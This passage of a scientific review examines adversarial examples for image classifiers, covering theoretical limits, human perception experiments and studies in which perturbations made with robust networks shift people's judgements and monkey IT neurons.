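In the limiting case of camouflage, the false object matches the real one in every feature the observer measures, so no evidence is left to tell them apart. "Isomorphic deception" is a convenient label for this case ("isomorphic" means "having the same form"), though the phrase has no settled meaning in the literature. It fits the view of the philosophers Artiga and Paternotte (2023), who in *Deception as Mimicry* treat deception as a kind of mimicry rather than mimicry as a kind of deception.

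Suppose a camera on a car photographs ten stop signs. Nine are real, and one is a print that produces exactly the same image. A classifier given only the image cannot tell them apart. If it always answers "real", it is wrong only about the print, an error rate of 10%. If it always answers "fake", the rate is 90%. If it answers at random, choosing "fake" one time in ten, the rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. No amount of training data or computing power can bring the rate below 10%.

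When some images are ambiguous and others are not, the lowest possible error rate is

sum over all images x of min[ P(x and real), P(x and fake) ]

because the best rule picks the likelier answer for each image and is wrong whenever the other answer is true. If half of the prints had a visible flaw, the ambiguous image would be fake only 5% of the time, measured over all ten-sign batches, and the best error rate would fall to 5%.

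Custy and Rowe's *Conditional Entropy for Deception Analysis* measures deception by the target's remaining uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. It models deception as a communication channel that always transmits one symbol correctly but sometimes changes the other into the first, just as a real sign always looks real and a fake one sometimes does. With perfect prints, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits both before and after the car's camera takes the picture, so the picture gives no information about whether the sign is real. If half of the prints are visibly flawed, the picture reduces the uncertainty to 0.28 bits.

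The rule with the fewest errors isn't always the best one, because some errors are worse than others. If ten objects look like identical toys but one is a disguised rifle, calling them all toys is right 90% of the time. But if missing a rifle is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to treat all ten as rifles and be wrong about nine.

Extra information helps only if it differs between the real and false objects. Ten more photographs from the same spot would be useless, but a view from the side would reveal that the print is flat. Touching it would also work, and so might context, since a stop sign in the middle of a field is suspicious. A deceiver can respond with a solid copy on a real post at a real junction, but must then match more features to remain undetected.

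In this sense, Turnbull and Čevora are right that the task makes some errors unavoidable. The argument needs no assumption about high dimensions or how images are spread out, and it applies to birds, people and networks. It also works with a perturbation budget of zero, because nobody alters the image. For the same reason, it doesn't explain the pig that becomes an airliner. The original and altered photographs are different images, and nothing prevents a classifier from calling both a pig.

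### Two images that people can't tell apart

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, starts from pairs of this second kind. A Doppelgänger of an image is a different image that a person can't tell apart from it at that moment and in that context. If a classifier labels the two images differently, Kamberov calls them adversarial Doppelgängers. In one example, most people can't distinguish two pictures of a cat, but MobileNetV2, a small image network, labels one "Persian" and the other "tabby".

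This definition replaces the norm with human perception. It is also stricter than the usual one, since people can easily tell most known adversarial examples from the originals when they compare them. In Kamberov's example, a one-step attack makes the same network classify a Labrador as a Weimaraner, and the added noise is plainly visible. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already traced the weakness of networks to a mismatch between which images a network treats as close and which images people do.

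Whether any classifier can avoid adversarial Doppelgängers depends on chains of inputs in which neighbours look the same. Suppose people notice a difference in brightness only if it is at least 2%. A row of 234 lamps can then rise in brightness from 1 to 100 with no visible difference between neighbours. Anyone can tell the first lamp from the last, but a classifier that labels the first dim and the last bright must give different labels to two neighbours that nobody can tell apart. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if enough groups of inputs have no such chain between them. Some classifier that uses all m of its labels avoids adversarial Doppelgängers exactly when there are at least m separate groups.

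The answer therefore depends on which images count. If every possible image file counts, any two can be joined by at most 255 steps that each change every pixel value by no more than 1/255. If people never notice such a step, every classifier with two or more labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. This is the boundary argument again, with the limit of human perception as the largest allowed change. Most of the images in between are blends that no camera would produce. If only natural photographs count, the classes may well be separate groups.

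Kamberov also asks whether robustness to Doppelgängers has to reduce accuracy. Assume the problem is well defined, and let K be the largest ratio between the probability of a class and the probability of one image's set of look-alikes within it. If a classifier correctly labels more than a fraction 1 − 1/K of every class, its errors in any class are too few to fill a set of look-alikes, so every image it gets wrong has a look-alike that it gets right. Kamberov calls such a classifier hypersensitive. All its errors are adversarial Doppelgängers, so it can become more robust only by becoming more accurate.

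The condition is very hard to meet for photographs. If one dog photograph in a million looks the same as a given one, K is at least a million and the classifier must label more than 99.9999% of dog photographs correctly. Look-alikes of real photographs are probably far rarer than that.

High accuracy alone offers little protection. Suppose that, for every image, a classifier gets one in a thousand look-alikes wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but an attacker who can search through the look-alikes can fool it on every image. There is always an error nearby, much as on the high-dimensional sphere, but here the cause is how evenly the classifier's errors are spread, not the geometry of the space.

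Under Kamberov's standard, a classifier shouldn't distinguish between images that people can't tell apart, which isn't always desirable. Two pictures may look identical to people but come from different image generators, and a classifier that tells them apart is right to do so. Turnbull and Čevora similarly argue that to outperform people, a system has to use fragile features that people don't notice. For such tasks, giving different answers for two images that look alike is an error only if the true answers are the same.

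### Changes that a classifier misses

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if the alteration is within the budget and changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. They call the familiar kind, in which the answer changes but the true class does not, "sensitivity-based". The handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels are changed is an invariance-based example for any classifier that still calls it a 3.

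| | True answers | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic deception | Different | See no difference if they have only the image | Gives the same answer |
| Adversarial Doppelgängers | Usually the same | See no difference | Gives different answers |
| Invariance-based example | Different | Give different answers | Gives the same answer |

Camouflage often resembles an invariance-based adversarial example. A branch with a well-hidden moth differs from a bare branch in a way that matters to a bird, but the bird responds to both as if they were bare. Camouflage also resembles a sensitivity-based attack if we compare the hidden moth with a conspicuous one, because the bird's response changes although a moth is present both times. Both descriptions are correct, but the bird fails because the hidden moth looks so much like bark, whereas the altered pig still looks very much like the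 original.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to produce invariance-based examples of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, the program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. Forty people labelled the results mixed with ordinary digits. When the program could change only a few pixels, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37%, and a researcher who altered digits by hand succeeded on 88%.

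Networks with defences did worse on these images than a network without any. The comparison covers only images that people labelled differently after the change. When a few pixels were changed, the undefended network agreed with people's new labels 80% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 2 agreed 27% of the time. After L-infinity changes of 0.3, the undefended network agreed 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never agreed. The L-infinity result is based on few images, because most changes of that size didn't alter the human label.

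### The trade-off between the two errors

Suppose tilting an image of a 3 slightly changes 60 pixels, while turning it into a 5 changes only 20. A classifier that keeps its answer under any change of up to 10 pixels may still fail on the tilted 3. Raising the limit to 60 forces the classifier to call the tilted digit a 3, but also forces it to call the 5 a 3. No single pixel limit ensures the right answer for both images. The same problem arises with any measure of distance that places some images of another class closer to the original than some images of the same class.

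The trade-off comes from requiring the same answer in every direction up to a fixed distance. A classifier need not make either error, since a perfect one would give the same answer despite the tilt and still recognise the 5. But a training method based only on the budget doesn't distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained with larger L-infinity budgets agreed less with people, and that even budgets below 0.1 made agreement worse than no defence.

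Such networks can still score well because datasets are more regular than the tasks they represent. In the standard digit dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one number, either −0.5 or 0.5, defines the true class. A second number, either −1 or 1, plays no part in the definition but matches the class in, say, 99% of the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number has a robust accuracy of 99% at an L-infinity budget of 0.99. However, changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's output.

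Extra knowledge about the task can reduce the problem. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, because clues that depend on the ink's exact position became less useful. When the budget was large, these networks still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

How much the trade-off matters for photographs is less clear, because current networks resist only small changes to them, but it appears at budgets that are not much larger. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Even at the standard budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of the attacked photographs they examined no longer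 fitted their labels. A classifier trained to ignore every change of 25/255 would therefore have to overlook some changes that people see.

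## People shown photographs altered to fool networks

Large enough changes to a photograph can alter what people see in it, but it is harder to tell whether people respond to changes as small as those that fool networks. Optical illusions don't settle the question because, as Elsayed and colleagues pointed out, they generally don't resemble small changes to natural images, and their designers don't find them by optimising a network's loss.

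In the checker-shadow illusion, for example, two squares of a drawn chessboard are exactly the same grey, but the one in the shadow of a cylinder looks much lighter. Knowing this doesn't make the illusion go away. But people misjudge only a shade of grey and still recognise the chessboard, and the drawing isn't a slightly altered copy of a picture that they see correctly.

Russell's *The illusion of sex* (2009) comes closer. It shows two copies of one face side by side, and the copy with more contrast looks female while the copy with less looks male. So a slight change to a realistic picture can switch its category. But the face is a blend of an average of 22 male faces and an average of 22 female ones, as Russell explains in a book chapter, *The Illusion of Sex* (2017). The starting picture therefore lies near the boundary between the categories, where any observer's answer has to switch.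 An ordinary adversarial example starts from a picture clearly in one category, such as a good photograph of a dog.

### Photographs flashed for a fifteenth of a second

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested photographs altered to fool networks on 38 people. An attacker can't compute the gradient of a loss through a human brain, so the researchers relied on transfer. They attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They placed a model of the retina in front of each network, a layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does when a person looks at the centre.

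The photographs showed cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbages. The attack altered each one to make networks assign it to the other class in its pair, with an L-infinity budget of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. This is four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and people could see the changes on the screen. The researchers used only images that fooled all ten networks.

In each trial, a participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen. A photograph replaced it for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten random high-contrast patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The masks cut short the brain's processing of the picture, leaving little time for later visual areas to send signals back to earlier ones. The ten networks had no such feedback. The short exposure also made people misjudge some unaltered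 photographs, so even a small extra difficulty would show up as more errors.

A visible perturbation could cause errors just by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the photograph. The table compares people with a network that was not among the ten.

| Pair | Network's accuracy, designed perturbation | Network's accuracy, flipped perturbation | People tested | People less accurate with the designed perturbation than with none | People less accurate with the designed perturbation than with the flipped one |
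|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 8.7% | 93% | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 9.4% | 91% | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 13% | 85% | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The designed perturbations reduced the network's accuracy by 72 to 84 percentage points compared with the flipped ones. The effect on people was far smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the increase in human errors at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

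The flipped control has a weakness, because the designed perturbation may cover the parts of the animal that people need to see while the flipped one covers something else. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran another test in which neither answer was right. During a session on cats and dogs, for example, the screen might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog". If the perturbation only hid information, it would not make people more likely to press either button. With a budget of 40, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for the spider and snake pair, which people also answered fastest.

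This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters to people who have little time to look, but it doesn't show that they share a strange weakness with networks. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the attack often altered textures and strengthened or broke up edges, so some of the aeroplanes may really have looked slightly more like dogs.

The most striking individual results come from very few people. Four out of six mistook the spider in one altered photograph for a snake when it flashed up, compared with one out of four for the unaltered photograph. None of the 13 people who could look at the altered photograph for as long as they liked called it a snake. In slides for a talk in September 2018, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the effect mostly vanishes with longer viewing.

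A larger test makes that less certain. Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The participants still misclassified 13.5% of the images with the designed perturbation, against 8.9% in the control condition. The 4.6-point difference is within the range for flashed images, although the participants and viewing conditions were different. The researchers accept that part of the original effect may come from perturbations that hide important details, which extra time can't restore.

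The press made the result sound much stronger. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* presented the images as the first to fool both people and computers, and illustrated the story with a picture of a cat that looks like a dog even after a long look. Elsayed and colleagues had not used that picture in the experiment. They had included it in their supplement as an illustration, and explained that the original photograph already looked rather like a dog. Like Russell's face, it was close to the boundary between two categories before it was altered.

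### Guessing what the machine said

Researchers have also shown people fooling images, which are abstract patterns or coloured static in which people see no object but which a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel or a robin. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label. They ran eight experiments online, with 200 people in most and 400 in one, using images from five earlier attacks.

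In the first experiment, people saw each of 48 patterns with two labels, the machine's and one taken at random from the labels of the other patterns. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found the agreement much weaker than it seemed. The table first gives the share of people who beat chance, which Zhou and Firestone reported, then the average share of answers that matched the machine's, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

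| Images | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | Which of eight images fits a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
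| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits, leaving out the original | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D models with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses blindly will match the machine on one pattern out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on two or more patterns, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count 45% of people who guessed blindly. The real participants clearly did better than that, but on average they agreed with the machine on only about five patterns. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with it on as many as half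 the patterns.

Some of this agreement is easy to explain. One pattern that a network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Other patterns have a colour or shape that fits many classes, which helps people rule out unsuitable labels. For example, a network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is a sensible guess if the alternatives are random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might contain such a curve, and they chose similar alternatives for nine other patterns too. With four labels to choose from, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, and another 100 agreed 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similar. Chance would give 25%. The network had chosen each label from 1,000 with more than 99% confidence.

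How often people agreed with the network also depended on which images were used. For each of ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues took the pattern that people had found most like the class and the one they had found least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets, but human agreement with it was well above chance for the first and below chance for the second. In another experiment, the researchers generated their own images of static, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

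Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if a perturbation is visible and transfers well between accurate systems, people will tend to think the image resembles its target. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the other labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when they were similar. The conjecture may therefore be true in the weak sense that the target fits better than a random class, but it doesn't follow that people would pick the target out of all the classes a network can assign.

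Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar labels by hand to make the task hard, so 28.5% is no more typical of human judgment than 74% is. Zhou and Firestone also argue that the comparison may be unfair to networks. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but the networks in these studies had to choose one of their labels for every image. They had no option for a pattern that looks a bit like a bagel but isn't one. This makes the fooling images less puzzling, but it doesn't explain why a network mislabels an altered photograph, since the correct label is then among its options.

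Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda photograph, even when forced to choose. They suggested that this failure might reflect the limits of the eye more than the way people classify objects. Some published perturbations are too small to change any pixel value on a monitor.

### Changes of two steps out of 255

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller perturbations affect people, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and no time limit. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) gives an idea of how visible such changes are. Its participants tried to detect altered photographs of faces in a task with three possible answers. They were right 35% of the time, about chance, at a budget of 4 steps and 60.8% of the time at 8 steps.

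People asked to name the object in a photograph name the real one, so a faint perturbation has no chance to influence their answer. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Since both versions show the same omelette, only the perturbations could influence the choice. Both images stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

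The researchers made the perturbations by attacking six networks together. During the attack they varied the angle, size and position of the image so that the result would still work on different screens and at different viewing distances. They ran three experiments of this type. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average.

| People | First version | Second version | Choices of the version that networks favour |
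|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | Altered to look more like its own class | Altered to look less like its own class | 53–55% |
| 396 | Altered towards another class | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| 389 | Altered towards another class | Altered towards a third class | 55–57% |

Each experiment rules out an explanation that another leaves open. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second compares perturbations of equal strength, but the designed perturbation distorts the picture more visibly than its mirror image does. Neither problem explains the third result, because people saw the same two pictures whether the question was about cats or trucks, and their choices changed with the question. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat makes little sense, and people may have interpreted the question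 in different ways.

The bias grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 steps. At 2 steps, people in the third experiment chose the targeted version 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias at this budget was about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants in each experiment, which psychologists would call a small effect.

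People were not aware of being influenced. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When participants had to classify one altered picture at a time, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

It is less clear what people were responding to. The model of the retina made no reliable difference, although Elsayed and colleagues had thought it important. In a further experiment with 396 people and a budget of 16, Veerabadran and colleagues found that the type of network did matter. People chose perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image to each other directly, as closer to the target class more often than those from convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations contained more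 edges, and people were somewhat more likely to choose images whose perturbations had more edges (a correlation of 0.16).

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real but faint patterns of the target class. If so, people and networks differ mainly in how much weight they give those patterns. The evidence for a shared sensitivity is consistent but weak. Across individual images, the correlation between human bias and an independent network's bias was between 0.13 and 0.29.

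### What a choice between two answers can show

A bias of 52% is easy to overrate. Suppose that a person picks up the designed signal in a share s of the trials and guesses in the rest. The targeted picture then wins in a share

s + (1 − s)/2

of all trials. For this to equal 52%, s has to be 4%. For the network's 85.3%, it has to be 71%. The signal could instead pull people very slightly in every trial, and the average doesn't show which is the case. Either way, nobody took the omelette for a cat.

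The experiment could detect such a small bias because it collected so many answers. The 389 people each made 96 real choices, for a total of about 37,000. If the four budgets were equally common, each had about 9,300 choices, and luck would typically shift its average by only half a percentage point. A single person who made 100 choices would pick the targeted picture about 52 times, which can't be distinguished from guessing.

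To lower robust accuracy, an attacker has the much harder task of making the classifier give the wrong label when the right one is available. People faced roughly this kind of test with the flashed photographs, the untimed version and the single altered pictures that Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify, and most of their answers were still correct. The time limit and the masks also make the flashed photographs weaker evidence about everyday vision. A driver may well get only a glimpse of a road sign, but doesn't normally see ten flashing patterns straight afterwards.

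Giving people only a few answers to choose from can exaggerate their agreement with a network, even when the alteration does change what they see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience given a few labels mostly chose "road" for a picture of a house altered within a budget of 8/255, as the attacked network did. Some might have said they couldn't tell if that had been an option, just as the labellers in the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues often saw no clear object.

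The choice of images can also make people and networks look less alike than they are. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two of four adversarially trained networks to disagree confidently. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels without a time limit, with ten people judging each picture. Each network matched individual human answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, while the majority view of the other participants matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

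The networks' average agreement with people had to be close to 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers for every picture and each human answer matched exactly one of them. Still, none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. So these networks and people draw partly similar boundaries between categories, which is enough for some perturbations to transfer.

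Even researchers who set out to influence people had to optimise their perturbations against networks. The small effects therefore don't show how well human vision would withstand an attack optimised against it directly. An attacker with a better model of human vision might achieve more, and images made with robust networks already change people's answers much more.

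## Images made with robust networks to change what people and monkeys see

In 2015, soon after researchers made images of static that fooled neural networks, a commenter on an internet forum asked whether someone with total knowledge of the commenter's visual system could show them a nearly random picture and convince them it was a lion. Another participant replied that nobody could construct adversarial examples for a human visual cortex. That is still true of white-box attacks, because nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a brain's response.

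Researchers have therefore looked for a network that responds to small changes as the brain does, so that attacks on the network also work on people. The ordinary networks used in the earlier tests on people were poor substitutes for the brain, and perturbations made with them changed few answers. Adversarially trained networks work much better.

### Why robust networks can stand in for a brain

A network can predict brain activity well and still be a poor model of the brain. Two networks may give the same predictions for every photograph in a test set but respond to quite different changes in those photographs.

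In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found this problem in models of the human brain. Using brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs, they fitted 14 ordinary networks to activity in the areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. The fitted models were about equally accurate, but a change with an L2 norm of 5, or about 3 of the 255 steps per pixel value, could drastically alter a model's prediction. A change designed for one model hardly affected the others, so the models can't all be right about which small changes matter to the brain.

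Robust networks predicted the brain scans about as well as standard networks and were harder to disturb. The larger changes needed to disturb them transferred better between models and made sense to a human viewer. For example, a change designed to raise the predicted activity of the face area made the picture look more like a face. Nobody scanned people while they looked at the altered pictures, so the study does not show which models a real brain resembles.

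Recordings from monkeys bring us closer to an answer. The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an ordinary and a robust version of the same network predicted IT neurons' responses to natural photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each version to design pictures meant to raise the neurons' activity by set amounts. Pictures from the robust version controlled the activity far more precisely. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns that the brain also ignores.

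### Photographs that people put in another category

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such attacks change people's answers. They took photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs, and altered them by attacking four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online. Each altered photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, without the masks that Elsayed and colleagues had used, and the participant chose one of the nine names with no time limit.

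The researchers concentrated on changes with a norm of up to 30, because they estimated that random noise of that size doesn't change what people see. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change with a norm of 30 typically shifts each color value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The difference between two unrelated photographs typically has a norm of about 130.

The network trained with a budget of 3 produced the most effective changes. At a budget of 30, changes meant to cause any wrong answer did so in about 90% of people's responses. When the researchers chose a target animal in advance, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect at this budget, and blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal didn't work either. In follow-up experiments, varying the viewing time between 100 and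 800 milliseconds made little difference.

The attack also worked on pictures unlike those the network had learned from:

| Starting picture | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the network's usual collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random static | 70% |

These effects are far larger than the increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in errors that Elsayed and colleagues caused with flashed photographs, even though they allowed larger changes (L2 up to 48.7) and gave viewers only about a third as long to look. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. People were still harder to fool than a second robust network trained in the same way. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the network's.

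### Whether the photographs keep their old labels

Comparison with random noise is a weak test of whether a change is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an L2 norm of only 19. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, point out that with a budget above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in the target object, without any model of vision. Two photographs are typically 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of a picture, or a square of 52 by 52 pixels. The robust network used the budget more efficiently, since pasting a small frog beside a dog would usually leave the dog in view.

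At a budget of 30, the old label is probably wrong for most of the altered photographs, since nine out of ten answers no longer name the dog, and giving people four times as long to look doesn't restore the original answer. The photographs still count as adversarial examples against people under the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label. But if people supply the correct label, the photographs are pictures of something else, like the handwritten 3 that became a 5. The theorem of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi applies to people only because it counts every change of answer, so it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

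The results at smaller budgets are harder to dismiss. At a budget of about 9, or 6 of the 255 steps per value, more than 10% of answers named the target, even though a change of that size could replace only about half a percent of a typical photograph. But some of the photographs may have been hard to recognise before they were changed, and an average doesn't show how many clear ones changed category.

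Robust networks can also make pictures easier to recognise, which suggests how the attack works. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs of animals to strengthen a robust network's response to the correct label. People then named the animals correctly more often, and the benefit grew with the size of the change allowed. Standard adjustments to features such as lighting and contrast didn't help. In pictures of moths, the network enlarged the wing spots that distinguish one species. Teaching beginners with such pictures, starting with the easiest, raised their margin above guessing on new, unaltered pictures by between 33% and 72%.

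If pushing a picture towards its own category gives people more evidence of what it shows, pushing it towards another category probably gives them evidence for that category and weakens the evidence for the original one. The altered dog would then be more like good mimicry than like the pig that a network labels an airliner.

The result for static is the most relevant to the lion question. People named the target more often when the attack started from static than from a photograph, perhaps because static contains no rival animal. But they had to choose one of nine animals and couldn't answer "nothing", so someone who picked "dog" wasn't necessarily convinced that there was a dog. Gaziv and colleagues also note that the altered static often looked unconvincing for some targets. If a person does see a clear dog, the picture is no longer random in any sense that matters to that person.

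### Moving neurons with nearly invisible changes

Neurons respond to much smaller changes than those that switch people's answers. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex, where each electrode picked up several neurons. For a picture x, a site's response r and a perturbation δ, they measured

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

where σ is how much the site's response normally varies from picture to picture. They then averaged this over many pictures.

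To find effective perturbations, the researchers fitted a robust network to the recordings, used it to design a perturbation for each site, showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and refitted the network with the new responses. They repeated this process over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of a perturbation of norm 1 grew 2.7-fold. People comparing the originals with pictures altered by perturbations of this size detected the change 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

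Units near the output of an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The sites may be more sensitive than this, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used the networks themselves.

Small changes could even override a site's usual responses to different categories of picture. One site responded most strongly to pressure gauges and only weakly to dogs, but after a change of norm 2.5, pictures of dogs excited it as much as the pressure gauges did. Across 17 sites, the average norm needed for this was 4.0, which is less than 3 of the 255 steps per value. With a norm of 10, pictures from the category a site responded to least produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the category it responded to most.

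In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to control several neural sites at once. In six experiments with three monkeys, they recorded about ten sites at a time, fitted a robust network to them overnight, and showed the monkeys altered photographs the next day. They wanted to push the group's activity in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. The activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in that direction, about 2.5 times the size of the unintended changes. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. In one demonstration, they plotted the changes in activity as a grid and could recognise the letters "MIT".

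The researchers saw almost no difference between the altered photographs and the originals. They didn't test whether the changes affected what the monkeys saw or did, and about ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT cortex.

### From a neuron's response to a judgement

The monkeys held their gaze on a dot while pictures flashed past, and did not have to judge what the pictures showed. Guo and colleagues asked how vision can seem so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. They suggested that either perception is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the neurons' errors, by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

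Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, see no paradox. They assume that the altered pictures didn't fool the monkey, and conclude that no small group of IT neurons determines an object's category. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

We can learn little about attacks on judgements from attacks on single neurons. Suppose a judgement depends on the average of 1,000 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perturbation that shifts one neuron by 3 shifts the average by only 0.003. Shifting every neuron by 0.1 in the same direction hardly affects any one of them, but it shifts the average by 0.1, which is about three times the average's standard deviation of 0.032, so the judgement may well change.

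*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence because it measured both monkeys' neurons and people's judgments. The researchers altered human faces to look like monkey faces and the reverse. They recorded face-selective neurons in two monkeys and asked people to classify the pictures, each shown for 1.5 seconds. The largest change to a pixel value was typically 28 on a scale of 0 to 255. Images made to fool 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect on either the neurons or the people.

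With other methods, a statistical classifier that read the species from the monkeys' neurons classified up to 21% of altered human faces as monkey faces, and up to 69% of altered monkey faces as human. Across all the altered pictures, the neurons' responses matched people's judgements about as closely as individual differences allow. In one control condition, however, the researchers turned one type of perturbation upside down, and the classifier still classified 16% of the human faces as monkey faces, but people did not. Because the neurons and the judgements came from different species, this doesn't prove that a neuron's response can change without the same animal's judgement changing, but it shows why one can't be inferred from the other.

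Electrodes offer a more direct way to link the two. *Model-Guided Microstimulation* chose places in high-level visual cortex to stimulate electrically.

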